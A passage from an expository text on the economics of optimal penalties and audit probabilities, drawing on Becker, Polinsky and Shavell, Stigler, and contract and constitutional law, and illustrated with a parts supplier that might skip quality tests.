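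Becker derives the general condition from the formula for society's loss. Let e_p be the percentage by which offences fall when p rises by 1%, and e_f the percentage by which they fall when f rises by 1%. If the best policy is neither minimal detection nor certain detection, it must satisfy

D′ + C′ = bpf(1/e_f − 1)

and

D′ + C′ + C_p/O_p = bpf(1/e_p − 1).

The left side of the first equation is the cost to society of one more offence: its net harm, D′, plus the extra work for police and courts, C′. The right side is what society saves on punishment if it allows that offence by making punishment milder. The second equation applies when society allows the extra offence by convicting less often. That also saves money on enforcement, so the added term C_p/O_p is negative. The left side of the second equation is therefore smaller than that of the first, so the right side must be smaller too.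 This is possible only if e_p is greater than e_f, which means offenders prefer risk.

If offenders were risk neutral or risk averse, no moderate policy could be best. Since the American data suggested that offenders prefer risk, Becker concluded that the best probability of conviction (p) and punishment (f) would generally be positive and finite. In his Nobel lecture, he said the state should weigh the money it saves by lowering the chance of conviction against the appeal of that lower chance to people who like risk, and should also consider how likely it is to punish the innocent.

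This argument against minimal detection depends on punishment causing a loss to society. With fines, b is zero, so both right sides become zero and the two equations cannot both hold. Later in the essay, Becker writes that a government free to choose both the fine and the chance of conviction should again bring that chance close to zero, unless society's loss includes something his formula leaves out. A buyer who fines a supplier is in the same position, as long as a larger penalty can still make up for fewer audits.

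Becker suggests that the formula may leave out two things. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe, which makes convictions more expensive. People may also object to punishing a few offenders heavily while identical offenders go free. Becker measures this inequality by the standard deviation of the punishment divided by its average, which equals √((1 − p)/p). It is zero if every offender is punished, 3 if one in ten is, and about 32 if one in a thousand is. If people dislike this inequality enough, society should not minimize detection even when offenders are risk averse.

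His inference about risk also depends on caught offenders keeping what they gained. Mungan and Klick (2014), in *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts, and Implied Risk Preferences*, show that if offenders forfeit their gains, a stronger response to certainty than to severity no longer implies a taste for risk. Suppose a risk-neutral thief steals 1,000 and has a 50% chance of being caught, losing the 1,000 and paying a fine of another 1,000. Raising the chance of capture by a tenth, to 55%, costs the thief another 100 on average, while raising the fine by a tenth costs only 50. The thief responds more to certainty because capture also takes away the stolen money. The difference shrinks when the penalty is large compared with the gain. For a supplier who would forfeit a gain of 1,000 and faces a 5% audit rate and a penalty of 19,000, the same two changes cost 100 and 95.

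### Should less certain punishments be more severe?

The condition F ≥ g/p appears to support Bentham's rule that punishment should be more severe when conviction is less likely. Becker calls the rule "seemingly plausible" but accepts it only when something outside the government's control fixes the chance of conviction. A government that chooses both the chance of conviction and the punishment will often want to move them in the same direction. If an offence becomes more harmful, preventing it is worth more money, so the government should both spend more on catching offenders and punish them more severely.

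In American figures for 1960, Becker found that murder was punished both more often and more severely than larceny. About 58% of known murders and 11% of known larcenies led to a finding of guilt, though he warned that these rates were subject to large errors. State prisoners served an average of 121 months for murder and 20 for larceny. Someone applying Bentham's rule across different crimes would have expected longer sentences for larceny, since it was less likely to be punished.

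The buyer of parts might likewise audit brake parts more often than door handles and also set a higher penalty for skipping the brake tests. For either part, a buyer with a fixed audit budget still has to set the penalty to at least g/p.

### Preventing all cheating or charging for the harm

The condition F ≥ g/p depends only on the agent's gain. Another rule, common in the economics of law, sets the penalty at h/p, the harm divided by the probability of paying. The two rules have different aims. Cooter (1999), in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, contrasts laws that forbid an act with laws that permit it at a price. To enforce a prohibition, the penalty has to take more than the offender gained. If the aim is only to make people take account of the damage they do, they should pay for exactly that damage and then decide for themselves whether to act.

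If every offender paid, the fine would equal the harm, h. When an offender pays only with probability p, a fine of h/p makes the expected payment equal to the harm, since p × h/p = h. Polinsky and Shavell show that this is the best fine for risk-neutral people when the chance of detection is fixed and they can afford to pay. People then commit the act only if their gain exceeds the harm to others.

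American lawyers know the rule mainly as an argument about punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts seeking to deter harm should ordinarily award them only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Cooter uses the example of the Exxon Valdez, an oil tanker that ran aground. The company could not have expected to escape liability because the whole world was sure to hear about the accident, so he sees no reason to multiply the damages.

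Craswell gives an example in which the multiplier is needed. A firm's operations have a 1% chance of causing a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage. The firm could change its operations to limit the damage to $5 million. The change is worth $10,000 to society, so the firm should make it if it costs less than that. But if the firm has only a one-in-four chance of having to pay for a leak, the change reduces its expected payments by only $2,500. Multiplying the damages by four restores the full $10,000.

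The two rules can set very different penalties for the supplier. In the table, the buyer audits 5% of batches, and h is the average harm from leaving a batch untested.

| | Cost of the test (g) | Harm if untested (h) | Penalty that makes cheating unprofitable (g/p) | Penalty that charges for the harm (h/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary batch | 1,000 | 3,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Harmless part | 1,000 | 300 | 20,000 | 6,000 |
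| Laboratory closed | 5,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 |

For the ordinary batch, either penalty makes the supplier run the test. For the harmless part, a penalty of 6,000 has an expected cost of only 300, so the supplier skips the test, saving 1,000 and doing 300 of harm. By this reckoning, the supplier and the buyer together are 700 better off than if the supplier had run the test, as a penalty of 20,000 would have forced it to do. When the laboratory is closed and testing costs 5,000, the supplier again skips the test under a penalty of 60,000, for a joint saving of 2,000. The buyer would have to set a penalty of 100,000 to prevent cheating even then.

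A buyer might still want to prevent all cheating, because a supplier who finds the laboratory closed can call the buyer and offer a discount on the untested batch. They can then share the 2,000 without a false certificate. Cooter makes a similar point about theft. The law could let people take his golf clubs and compensate him afterwards, but it makes them buy the clubs because a sale is a cheaper way than a trial to find out what they are worth.

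The choice of rule also depends on whether the offender's gain should count as a benefit to society. It counts in Becker's model, where D(O) is harm minus gain. Polinsky and Shavell note that some writers object to counting the gains from certain harmful acts. If society ignores those gains, it should want more deterrence, possibly complete deterrence.

### How exact the penalty has to be

A penalty meant to prevent all cheating only has to be large enough. Craswell observes that when the rule is clear and courts apply it without error, the penalty could in theory be infinite without affecting anyone who complies. A penalty meant to charge for harm has to be set exactly, because a firm that must pay for every leak, however careful it is, cannot escape the penalty by complying and will spend too much on preventing leaks if the penalty is too high. Suppliers may likewise spend too much on precautions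 if audits sometimes condemn honest ones.

In one of Cooter's examples, a violation does 10,000 of harm, half of violators escape liability, and complying costs 6,000. If damages only equal the harm, a violator expects to pay 5,000 and so saves 1,000 by violating. Cooter would double the damages to 20,000, which is the harm divided by the chance of having to pay, although anything above 12,000 would make violating unprofitable. If complying cost only 4,000, damages equal to the harm would be enough.

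The harm rule is no longer exact when society has to pay for detection. Polinsky and Shavell show that the expected fine should then be somewhat less than the harm. Suppose the harm is 3,000, the penalty is 60,000, and the cost of testing is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 5,000. Lowering the audit rate from 5% to 4.95% saves 0.20 per batch on audits. It changes the supplier's decision only when testing costs between 2,970 and 3,000, which is the case for 0.6% of batches. Skipping the test on those batches causes an average net loss of 15, so the loss averaged over all batches is 0.09, less than the 0.20 saved.

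The gain can also be hard to measure. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, consider an act that brings the offender 1,000. If a court estimates the gain at 950 and charges that amount, the offender still makes 50, whether the harm is 2,000 or 200,000. If the court charges for the harm instead, it can misestimate the harm by a large amount and still deter acts whose harm far exceeds the gain.

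In one example, a million people have gains and harms spread evenly from $1 to $100. Everyone the court finds negligent pays, and people know the court's errors in advance. If the court misjudges both gain and harm by up to a dollar, charging for the gain reduces social welfare, the total of gains minus harms, by 32% from its best possible level, while charging for the harm reduces it by less than 1%. Even if the court can misjudge the harm by up to $25, charging for the harm reduces welfare by only 4%.

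The gain rule does so badly here because the court charges exactly what it estimates the gain to be, so any underestimate makes the act profitable. A buyer who wants every batch tested can avoid this by adding a margin. If the test costs the supplier between 800 and 1,500, the buyer should set the penalty at 1,500 divided by the audit rate, which is 30,000 when one batch in twenty is audited.

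## Deciding how large the penalty can be

### What the supplier can pay

A supplier that owns 5,000 loses 5,000 whether the contract sets the penalty at 30,000 or at 30 million. Economists call this limit on losses limited liability. It sets a minimum audit rate, because F ≥ g/p is the same condition as p ≥ g/F. If skipping a test saves 1,000 and the supplier can pay at most 50,000, the audit rate must be at least 2% to deter cheating. If the supplier can pay at most 5,000, the rate must be at least 20%, which raises the buyer's average audit cost per batch from 8 to 80 when each audit costs 400. A supplier that can pay less than 1,000 would profit from cheating even if the buyer audited every batch.

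The money saved by cheating can go towards the penalty. A supplier that owns 5,000 and still has the 1,000 it saved can lose 6,000, which lowers the minimum audit rate from 20% to about 17%. But the supplier may have less at the time of the audit than when it signed the contract. Shareholders do not normally owe their company's debts, so the owners of a parts company can pay themselves its profits before an audit, or run the contract through a subsidiary with few assets.

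A limit on wealth matters less if the penalty is for the act rather than the harm. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank, which has a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage. The state has to charge $10 million if it punishes only ruptures, but $1 million is enough if it can punish the use of the tank, and the firm is more likely to have that much. An audit scheme already has this advantage, because the buyer penalizes the missing test without waiting for a part to fail.

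When agents differ in wealth, the largest useful penalty differs too. Polinsky and Shavell (1984), in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, consider a richer and a poorer group who face the same chance of detection. The best policy fines the poorer group everything they have, and some of them still commit acts that do more harm than good. The richer group should pay more, but not necessarily everything. If the harm is 3,000 and the chance of detection is 5%, a fine of 60,000 makes the expected fine equal to the harm. Someone with a million would pay that amount, while someone with 10,000 would pay all 10,000.

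A poorer agent calls for more audits if the principal insists on preventing all cheating, but not always if the principal is willing to tolerate some, according to a 2018 article in the law and economics journal GJLE. When fines are far too low to deter most offenders, a rise in what offenders can pay makes detection more worthwhile, so the fine and the chance of detection should rise together. At the extreme, catching offenders who have nothing brings no deterrence.

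The table gives an example in which a supplier's testing cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 5,000, an untested batch does 3,000 of harm, and an audit costs 400. The best audit rate minimizes the total cost of harm, testing and audits.

| Most the supplier can pay | Best audit rate | Expected penalty for skipping a test |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 0 |
| 800 | 62.5% | 500 |
| 1,500 | 100% | 1,500 |
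| 5,000 | 52% | 2,600 |
| 60,000 | 4.9% | 2,967 |

Auditing every batch from the supplier in the top row would cost 400 per batch. The audits would change the supplier's decision only when testing costs less than 500, which happens a tenth of the time, and each changed decision would save an average of 2,750. The average saving is therefore 275 per batch, which is less than the cost of the audit, so the buyer does better not to audit, and better still to find another supplier.

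### Bonds, premiums and prison

A buyer can ask the supplier to deposit 20,000 before work begins and to forfeit it if an audit finds an untested batch. The deposit stops the supplier from spending or hiding the money, though it does not increase the supplier's wealth. If the deposit earns interest for the supplier, an honest supplier loses little by making it. A supplier without 20,000 can pay a bank or an insurer to guarantee the sum, although the guarantor will want to know how likely it is to lose its money.

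Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, noted a drawback of bonds in employment. An employer who keeps forfeited bonds has a reason to accuse honest workers of shirking. Their own model uses a different penalty, dismissal from a job that pays better than the alternative. The employer cannot fine a shirker and catches one only some of the time, so the wage must satisfy

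w ≥ e + rV + (r + b)e/q.

Here e is the cost of effort to the worker, and q is the chance of catching a shirker in each period. The interest rate is r, and b is the chance in each period that the job ends for some unrelated reason. V is the lifetime value of being unemployed, so rV is what the worker gives up in each period by taking the job. The last term is a premium whose only purpose is to give the worker something to lose. It grows as detection becomes rarer, and it grows as the job becomes less secure, because a worker who expects to leave soon loses less if dismissed.

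The same formula gives a premium for the supplier. Suppose interest and the chance that the buyer stops ordering add up to 1% per batch, the test costs 1,000 and the buyer audits 5% of batches. The premium must be at least 0.01 × 1,000/0.05 = 200 per batch. The supplier then has about 20,000 of future profit at stake, which deters cheating as well as a fine of 20,000 would.

The premium costs the buyer far more than a fine, however, because the buyer only has to threaten a fine but must pay an honest supplier the premium on every batch. At a 5% audit rate, the buyer spends 20 on audits and 200 on the premium. Auditing about 16% of batches would be better, since audits would cost 63 and the premium would fall to 63. Below that rate, the premium rises by more than the buyer saves on audits, so the maximal-penalty result no longer holds.

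The premium also fails if the supplier knows which batch will be its last, since it then has no future premiums to lose. The buyer can hold back some of the payment until the end, which works like a bond that the supplier earns instead of posting. The premium also fails if a dismissed supplier can immediately find an equally generous customer. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, every employer has the same reason to pay a premium, so the higher wages reduce the number of jobs. Dismissal then punishes workers because they face a spell of unemployment.

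The state can also use prison, but Polinsky and Shavell (1984) show that it should first fine offenders as much as they can pay. Suppose a day in prison is as bad for an offender as losing 100 and costs the public 60. If an offender has 5,000 and deterrence requires a punishment equivalent to losing 20,000, the court could impose a fine of 5,000 and 150 days in prison, or a fine of 2,000 and 180 days. Both deter equally well, but the second costs society 4,800 more, or 160 for each of the 30 extra days, whereas a fine only transfers money.

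When offenders cannot pay a larger fine, whether to add prison depends on how many people would offend despite the threat. A longer sentence prevents some offences, but the state has to impose it on everyone it catches. If the threat makes everyone comply, as it may when the law punishes only a clear and avoidable fault, no one is imprisoned and the threat costs almost nothing.

Very long prison sentences may also add little deterrence. In their survey, Polinsky and Shavell suggest that the stigma of prison comes mostly from having been there at all, and that offenders care less about years far in the future. If so, offenders respond to longer sentences as Becker's risk-preferring offenders do, and the best sentence may be shorter than the maximum.

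A private buyer cannot send anyone to prison, and neither can a supplier whose own technician has skipped the tests. The supplier can cut the technician's pay or dismiss them, but Polinsky and Shavell (1993) doubt that such threats are always enough to deter employees from offenses such as bid rigging. They argue that the state may be able to extract more money from an employee than the firm can, partly because the state can use the threat of jail to make the employee borrow to pay a fine, while a firm collecting a civil judgment cannot. Employees who face such fines will demand higher pay, so the firm bears part of the cost. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the firm's own liability should therefore be the harm minus whatever the employee pays.

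### When agents dislike risk

If the supplier is rich enough, the buyer must still decide whether to use the largest penalty available. Becker thought risk aversion strengthened the case for rare, severe fines. Polinsky and Shavell (1979), in *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, reached a different conclusion by counting the risk as a loss to the people who bear it. In their model, some people gain more from an act than others lose by it, and ideally those people go ahead. The largest fine is still best if people are risk-neutral, but if they are risk-averse, a smaller fine with a higher chance of detection can be better, because those who go ahead would otherwise face a small chance of ruin.

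Suppose the supplier has 50,000 and its utility is the square root of its wealth. On ordinary days the test costs 1,000, and the buyer wants the supplier to run it. On one day in ten the laboratory is closed, testing costs 5,000, and an untested batch causes only 3,000 of harm, so the supplier should skip the test and accept the chance of a penalty. Each row of the table pairs a penalty with the lowest audit rate that makes the supplier test on ordinary days. The loss from risk is the amount above the average penalty that the supplier would pay to remove the uncertainty.

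| Penalty | Audit rate | Average penalty for an untested batch | Loss from risk for an untested batch | Audits plus risk, averaged over all batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.1% | 573 | 304 | 35 |
| 25,000 | 3.4% | 861 | 125 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 953 | 43 | 42 |

The buyer spends the least on audits when the penalty is largest, but the middle row has the lowest total cost. If the laboratory closed on only one day in a hundred, the totals would be about 8, 15 and 39, and the largest penalty would be best again.

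The buyer bears this cost as lost revenue. A fine of 50,000 brings in an average of only 573 from each untested batch but burdens the supplier by nearly 900. Polinsky and Shavell describe the same problem for the state, where severe fines on risk-averse people raise less money than milder, more frequent fines that deter equally well, and taxpayers must make up the difference. They also show that the largest possible fine cannot be best if detection is cheap enough and people are not too poor. If detection were free, the state would catch every offender and set the fine equal to the harm, and a very small detection cost changes this policy only slightly.

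If audits make no mistakes and the penalty deters everyone, nobody pays it or bears any risk. The largest possible penalty is then best, no matter how risk averse people are. A buyer who can verify that the laboratory is closed can move closer to this case by excusing the supplier from testing during the closure. Suppliers who should skip the test then face no penalty, and the buyer can threaten the rest with a ruinous one.

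Kaplow (1989), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, shows that the largest penalty is not necessarily right even for acts that nobody should commit, such as tax evasion. Offenders can pay only so much, so deterring all of them may require more detection than it is worth. Those who still offend bear the risk of being fined, and that risk counts as a cost even though they should not have offended. The state can reduce this cost by deterring more people, so that fewer bear the risk, or by lowering the fine, so that each of them bears less.

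Kaplow gives an example of each. Everyone has a wealth of 12 and can commit an act that does 1 of harm. Nine people in ten would gain 0.1 from the act, and the tenth would gain 1, which equals the harm. If people are risk neutral, the state should deter only the first group. It does so with a detection rate of 0.83% and a fine of about 12, their entire wealth. Spending more to deter the others would be wasteful, since their acts do no net harm.

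In the first example, people are risk averse and detection is extremely cheap. The state should now deter everyone by raising the detection rate to 3.94% and fining offenders everything they have. Preventing the acts that yield a gain of 1 brings no benefit in itself, but it spares a tenth of the population the risk of a fine, which is worth more than the small extra cost of detection.

In the second example, detection costs much more, and a rate of 3.94% would cost 0.94 per person, nearly as much as all the harm it could prevent. The state should again deter only the people who would gain 0.1. But the best detection rate is 0.6%, and the best fine is 9.84, even though offenders could pay about 11.9. Raising the fine to 11.9 would save the state a little on detection but expose the tenth of the population who offend anyway to more risk.

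Kaplow assumes that people cannot insure against fines. If they could do so at a fair price, anyone who intended to offend would buy full cover, and the state could treat them as risk neutral. He also doubts that risk explains why actual fines are so low, since making a very small fine slightly larger would add hardly any risk. In 2005, Polinsky and Shavell reported that in the United States most parking fines were below $50, and people who underpaid their income tax typically owed a penalty of 20% of the shortfall, with about a 2% chance of an audit. They thought the authorities could readily double such fines and cut enforcement without losing deterrence.

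### Leaving room to punish worse offences

In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published in 1970), Stigler raises another objection to severe penalties for minor offences. If the law cuts off a thief's hand for taking $5, the thief might as well take $5,000. If it executes people for minor assault, an assailant has no reason to stop short of murder. Stigler calls the incentive to stop at the lesser offence "marginal deterrence". To provide it, the expected penalty has to rise at least as fast as the gain from a larger offence. Beccaria and Bentham had made similar remarks, but Stigler appears to have coined the term.

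Suppose each batch of parts needs ten tests costing 1,000 each, and the supplier faces a flat penalty of 50,000 and a 2% chance of an audit. The expected penalty is 1,000, which is just enough to stop the supplier from skipping one test. A supplier who skips all ten saves 10,000 and faces the same expected penalty.

The supplier has only 50,000, so raising the penalty to 500,000 would not help. The buyer has to raise the audit rate to 20% instead, which makes the expected penalty for skipping ten tests 10,000. At that rate, a flat penalty of 50,000 would deter anyone from skipping either one ordinary test or all ten. A penalty of 5,000 for each missing test would do the same, but the two schemes differ when there is an offence that neither can prevent.

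Suppose a laboratory closure raises the cost of one of the ten tests from 1,000 to 12,000. The supplier skips that test whether the penalty is a flat 50,000 or 5,000 per skipped test. Under the flat penalty, skipping the other nine adds nothing to the penalty, so the supplier skips them too. Under the per-test penalty, skipping each of the others adds an expected penalty of 1,000, which equals the cost of running it, so any amount above 5,000 per test would make the supplier run them. The disadvantage is that the penalty for skipping a single test is much lower. The supplier would skip a test that costs 2,000, which the flat penalty would have prevented.

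Polinsky and Shavell describe the same conflict between deterring people from offending at all and persuading those who do offend to do less harm. In their model, there is a lesser and a greater offence, the state has already chosen the detection rate, and the fine for the greater offence is the offender's entire wealth. If each person has the opportunity to commit only one of the two, the expected fine for the lesser offence should equal its harm. If people can choose between them, it should be somewhat lower, so that some offenders switch from the greater offence to the lesser. Lowering it also leads some new people to commit the lesser offence, but a small reduction draws in only people whose gain is about as large as the harm, so society loses almost nothing.

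A supplier can also build up a large offence from many small ones. Stigler gives the chance of at least one conviction in n offences as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of conviction for each offence. With an audit rate of 2%, a supplier who skips the tests on ten batches, saving 1,000 on each, has an 18% chance of being caught at least once. If the most it can lose is 50,000, its expected loss is about 9,100, less than the 10,000 it saves. If it skips the tests on a hundred batches, it saves 100,000 and its expected loss is about 43,000.

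The buyer can prevent this by learning the audit result for each batch before ordering the next, and by no longer buying from a supplier it catches. Each skipped test then carries its own 2% chance of losing 50,000. If the buyer instead audits all the batches together at the end of the year, the supplier's wealth limits the total penalty for that year's cheating.

Worse offences may also need heavier penalties when nobody is choosing between offences. A tax auditor may find many kinds of error in a return, and a factory inspector may find several violations on one visit. Polinsky and Shavell use the term general enforcement for cases like these, where the same effort sets the chance of detection for many offences. The fine should then rise with the harm and reach the offender's entire wealth only for the most harmful acts.

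Suppose an inspector's visits catch 10% of violations at a supplier that can pay at most 50,000. A missing label does 100 of harm, so the fine should be 1,000 to make the expected fine equal the harm. A missing brake test does 10,000 of harm and would call for a fine of 100,000, which is twice what the supplier can pay. If the inspector visited half as often, the fine for a missing label could rise to 2,000 to compensate, but the expected fine for a missing brake test would fall from 5,000 to 2,500. The brake tests therefore justify frequent visits, which make a large fine for labels unnecessary.

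### Resisting and avoiding the penalty

Collecting a penalty also costs money. Polinsky and Shavell (1990), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, add this cost to the fine for harm. The total fine is h/p + k, where h is the harm, p is the probability of being caught and k is the cost of imposing the fine. If a polluter does $10,000 of harm, has a 50% chance of being caught and would cost the state $3,000 to fine, the fine should be $23,000. The polluter's expected payment is then $11,500, which covers the harm and the expected cost of collection. The state should not add the cost of testing the lake for pollution, because it would have spent that money whether or not this polluter offended.

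The best fine is lower than the formula suggests if people resist large fines more than small ones, for example by hiding assets, because each increase in the fine then makes every fine more expensive to collect. Larger fines also give people more reason to avoid detection, and Polinsky and Shavell find that this could make the best fine higher or lower. If offenders become harder to catch, the state spends less on collecting fines, but raising the fine may also reduce the expected punishment.

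Their formula leaves out what offenders spend to avoid detection. Arun Malik (1990) included that spending in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* and found that the best fine can then be below the maximum, even for risk-neutral offenders. A supplier might pay 300 to forge a test log that fools half of all audits. With an audit rate of 5% and a penalty of F, forgery lowers the expected penalty from 0.05F to 0.025F, so it is worth 300 only if F is above 12,000.

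A penalty of 20,000 would deter cheating if the supplier could not forge the log. With forgery, cheating costs the supplier 300 plus an expected penalty of 500, which is less than the 1,000 it saves. The buyer has to raise the penalty to 28,000 to bring the total cost of cheating to 1,000. This is still cheap if it stops all cheating, because then nobody pays for a forgery. But a supplier whose test costs 5,000 will cheat whether the penalty is 12,000 or 28,000. Raising it from 12,000 to 28,000 increases this supplier's average penalty only from 600 to 700, and makes it spend 300 on a forgery that benefits only the forger.

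In this example, a higher penalty never makes cheating more attractive, because the supplier could forge the log under a lower penalty too. But a higher penalty deters less per unit of money threatened. The buyer could instead spend more on each audit and have the auditor retest a few parts, so that a forged log no longer helps.

### What courts will enforce

A court may refuse to enforce a penalty even if the supplier could afford it. In England, people once secured promises with penal bonds, under which someone who failed to repay a debt on time typically owed twice the amount. By the seventeenth century, courts of equity were relieving debtors of the excess, and English judges still refuse to enforce a contractual penalty. In *Dunlop Pneumatic Tyre v New Garage* (1915), the House of Lords distinguished a penalty from a genuine estimate of the loss and treated a sum as a penalty if it was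 extravagant compared with the greatest loss the breach could cause.

The UK Supreme Court relaxed this test in 2015, when it decided *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* and *ParkingEye v Beavis* together. A court now asks whether the sum is out of all proportion to any legitimate interest the innocent party has in the contract being performed. In *ParkingEye*, the Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge on a driver who had overstayed in a free car park. The operator had lost nothing directly, but it had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available. English law therefore allows a contract term to aim at deterrence, within limits.

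American courts generally tie agreed damages more closely to the loss. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, allows the parties to agree on damages that are reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. It treats an unreasonably large sum as an unenforceable penalty. The Uniform Commercial Code has a similar rule for sales of goods, which would cover the parts.

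These rules compare the agreed sum with the consequences of a breach, whereas F ≥ g/p depends on the gain from cheating and the chance of detecting it. A buyer who loses 3,000 from an untested batch could argue that a penalty of 20,000 makes up for the nineteen batches in twenty that it does not audit, but a court might not accept this. If the court allowed only 3,000, the audit rate would have to rise from 5% to 33%, and the cost of audits from 20 to 133 per batch.

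The buyer can try to write the contract without a penalty clause. The English rule applies only to what a party owes for breaking the contract, so it may not cover a bonus for a clean audit record or a right to stop ordering. But judges look at the substance of a term as well as its wording. A bonus large enough to replace a heavy penalty is also expensive if an honest supplier earns it.

Public authorities can impose fines that a private contract cannot, but constitutions limit these too. The English Bill of Rights of 1689 and the Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution both prohibit excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man had tried to take $357,144 out of the country, which was legal, without filing the required report. The US Supreme Court refused to let the government confiscate all of the money because this would have been grossly disproportionate to the offence.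 In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the court held that the ban on excessive fines also binds the states.

The Supreme Court has also limited punitive damages, under the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected an award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation, and wrote that few awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If total damages are to equal h/p, the punitive part must be (1 − p)/p times the harm. A limit of nine therefore allows the full multiplier only when the injurer has at least a 10% chance of having to pay. The court left room for higher ratios in some cases, including those where the injury is hard to detect, and p is therefore low enough for the formula to require them.

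### A capped fine in outsourced computing

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in outsourced computing. Someone who sends a calculation to a contractor often cannot check the answer without repeating the work, and a lazy contractor can save money by returning a guess. Mira Belenkiy and colleagues (2008), in *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation*, considered volunteer projects such as SETI@home, which spread a large calculation over many people's computers. They worked out rewards and fines that would keep self-interested contractors honest if the organizer repeated a random share of the jobs.

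Viet Pham, MHR Khouzani and Carlos Cid (2014), in *Optimal Contracts for Outsourced Computation*, added an upper limit on the fine that the client can enforce. Let r be the reward, c the cost of doing the job, and F the fine. An honest contractor earns r − c. A lazy one earns r if the client does not check and loses F if it does, on the assumption that a wrong answer forfeits the reward. Honesty pays if

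p(r + F) ≥ c, or equivalently p ≥ c/(r + F).

The reward helps to deter cheating because the contractor can lose it, so once the fine reaches its limit, the client can raise the reward instead of checking more often. The table shows the cheapest contract for a job that costs the contractor 10 to do and would cost the client 40 to repeat.

| Largest enforceable fine | Reward | Share of jobs checked | Total cost to the client per job |
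|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50% | 40 |
| 30 | 10 | 25% | 20 |
| 390 | 10 | 2.5% | 11 |

A client who cannot impose any fine should pay the contractor twice what the job costs, for the same reason that Shapiro and Stiglitz's employers pay a premium. Paying only the job's cost of 10 would force the client to check every job, at a total cost of 50. With an enforceable fine of 30, the premium is not worth paying. These checking rates assume that a guess is always wrong. If the job has a yes-or-no answer and a guess is right half the time, the client must check twice as often for the same reward and fine.

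Pham, Khouzani and Cid also consider giving the same job to two contractors and comparing the answers, which can be cheaper than having the client repeat it. But the contractors might agree to return the same wrong answer. To prevent this, Changyu Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, had both contractors place deposits with a blockchain program that pays out automatically under rules fixed in advance. A contractor who reports the other for colluding receives a reward and avoids the penalty. The client can collect the fine without a court, but it cannot collect more than the contractors have deposited.

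## Protecting honest parties from mistaken findings

So far, we have assumed that an audit never wrongly finds cheating by a supplier who tests every batch. In practice, a technician may run the test but lose the log, or the auditor may open the wrong file. Let d be the probability that an audit of an untested batch finds the cheating, and let e be the false positive rate, the probability that an audit of a tested batch wrongly finds cheating.

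A supplier who skips the test gains g and pays F with probability pd. One who runs the test pays F with probability pe. A risk-neutral supplier therefore prefers honesty if

−peF ≥ g − pdF, or equivalently p(d − e)F ≥ g.

If audits catch 95% of untested batches and wrongly condemn 2% of tested ones, pF must be at least 1,000/0.93, or about 1,075. Honesty now costs the supplier peF on average. At the smallest pF that deters cheating, this expected loss is

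ge/(d − e),

which is about 21.5 per batch. It does not depend on how the buyer divides pF between the audit rate and the penalty, but the division determines how often mistakes strike and how much each one costs.

| Audit rate | Penalty | Honest batches wrongly penalized | Chance of a wrongful penalty in 100 honest batches | Audit cost per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,150 | 1 in 100 | 63% | 200 |
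| 1% | 107,500 | 1 in 5,000 | 2% | 4 |

At the higher audit rate, an honest supplier can treat mistaken penalties as a routine expense. At the lower rate, it will probably never pay one, but a single mistake could bankrupt it.

If the scheme deters everyone, every guilty finding is false. Even if the supplier skips one test in a hundred, about two-thirds of guilty findings are false. In 10,000 audits, the auditor would catch 95 of the 100 untested batches and wrongly condemn 198 of the 9,900 tested ones.

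### Paying honest suppliers for the risk

An extra 21.5 per batch compensates a risk-neutral supplier for the expected loss. The buyer recovers this money on average through mistaken penalties, so it also has a reason to make false findings deliberately.

A risk-averse supplier needs more compensation for the risk of a mistaken penalty. Suppose it owns 110,000 and its utility is the square root of its wealth. The risk is then as bad as a certain loss of 21.6 per batch when the buyer audits half of all batches, and 37.4 when the buyer audits 1%. In either case, the buyer recovers only 21.5 per batch on average from mistaken penalties, so the rare, large penalty costs the buyer almost 16 per batch in compensation for risk.

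The larger penalty also deters a supplier who is thinking of cheating, so the buyer can audit fewer than 1% of batches. The table shows the lowest audit rate that keeps this supplier honest at each penalty.

| Penalty | Audit rate | Audit cost per batch | Loss from risk per batch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,150 | 50% | 200 | 0.1 | 200 |
| 20,000 | 5.1% | 20.5 | 1.0 | 22 |
| 70,000 | 1.2% | 5.0 | 4.3 | 9 |
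| 107,500 | 0.6% | 2.4 | 9.4 | 12 |

The penalty of 70,000 is cheaper than the one that takes nearly everything the supplier owns, even though the supplier never cheats in any row. Without errors, the largest penalty would be best here because nobody would pay it. Polinsky and Shavell, citing Block and Sidak (1980), similarly argue that because law-abiding people often far outnumber offenders, sparing them the risk of a mistaken fine can justify a substantially smaller one. If people are risk neutral, the largest fine remains best despite the errors.

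A penalty that inflicts an infinite loss of utility fails if there is any chance of error. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrongly condemned makes a supplier's expected utility minus infinity, so no fee can persuade it to sign. Raising a finite penalty while auditing less often avoids this problem, but it never brings the burden on honest suppliers close to zero. This is because a guilty finding in an audit is 47.5 times as likely for an untested batch as for a tested one, whatever the penalty. In Mirrlees's bell-curve example, the burden does shrink, because more extreme outputs are stronger evidence of slacking.

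### How errors weaken deterrence

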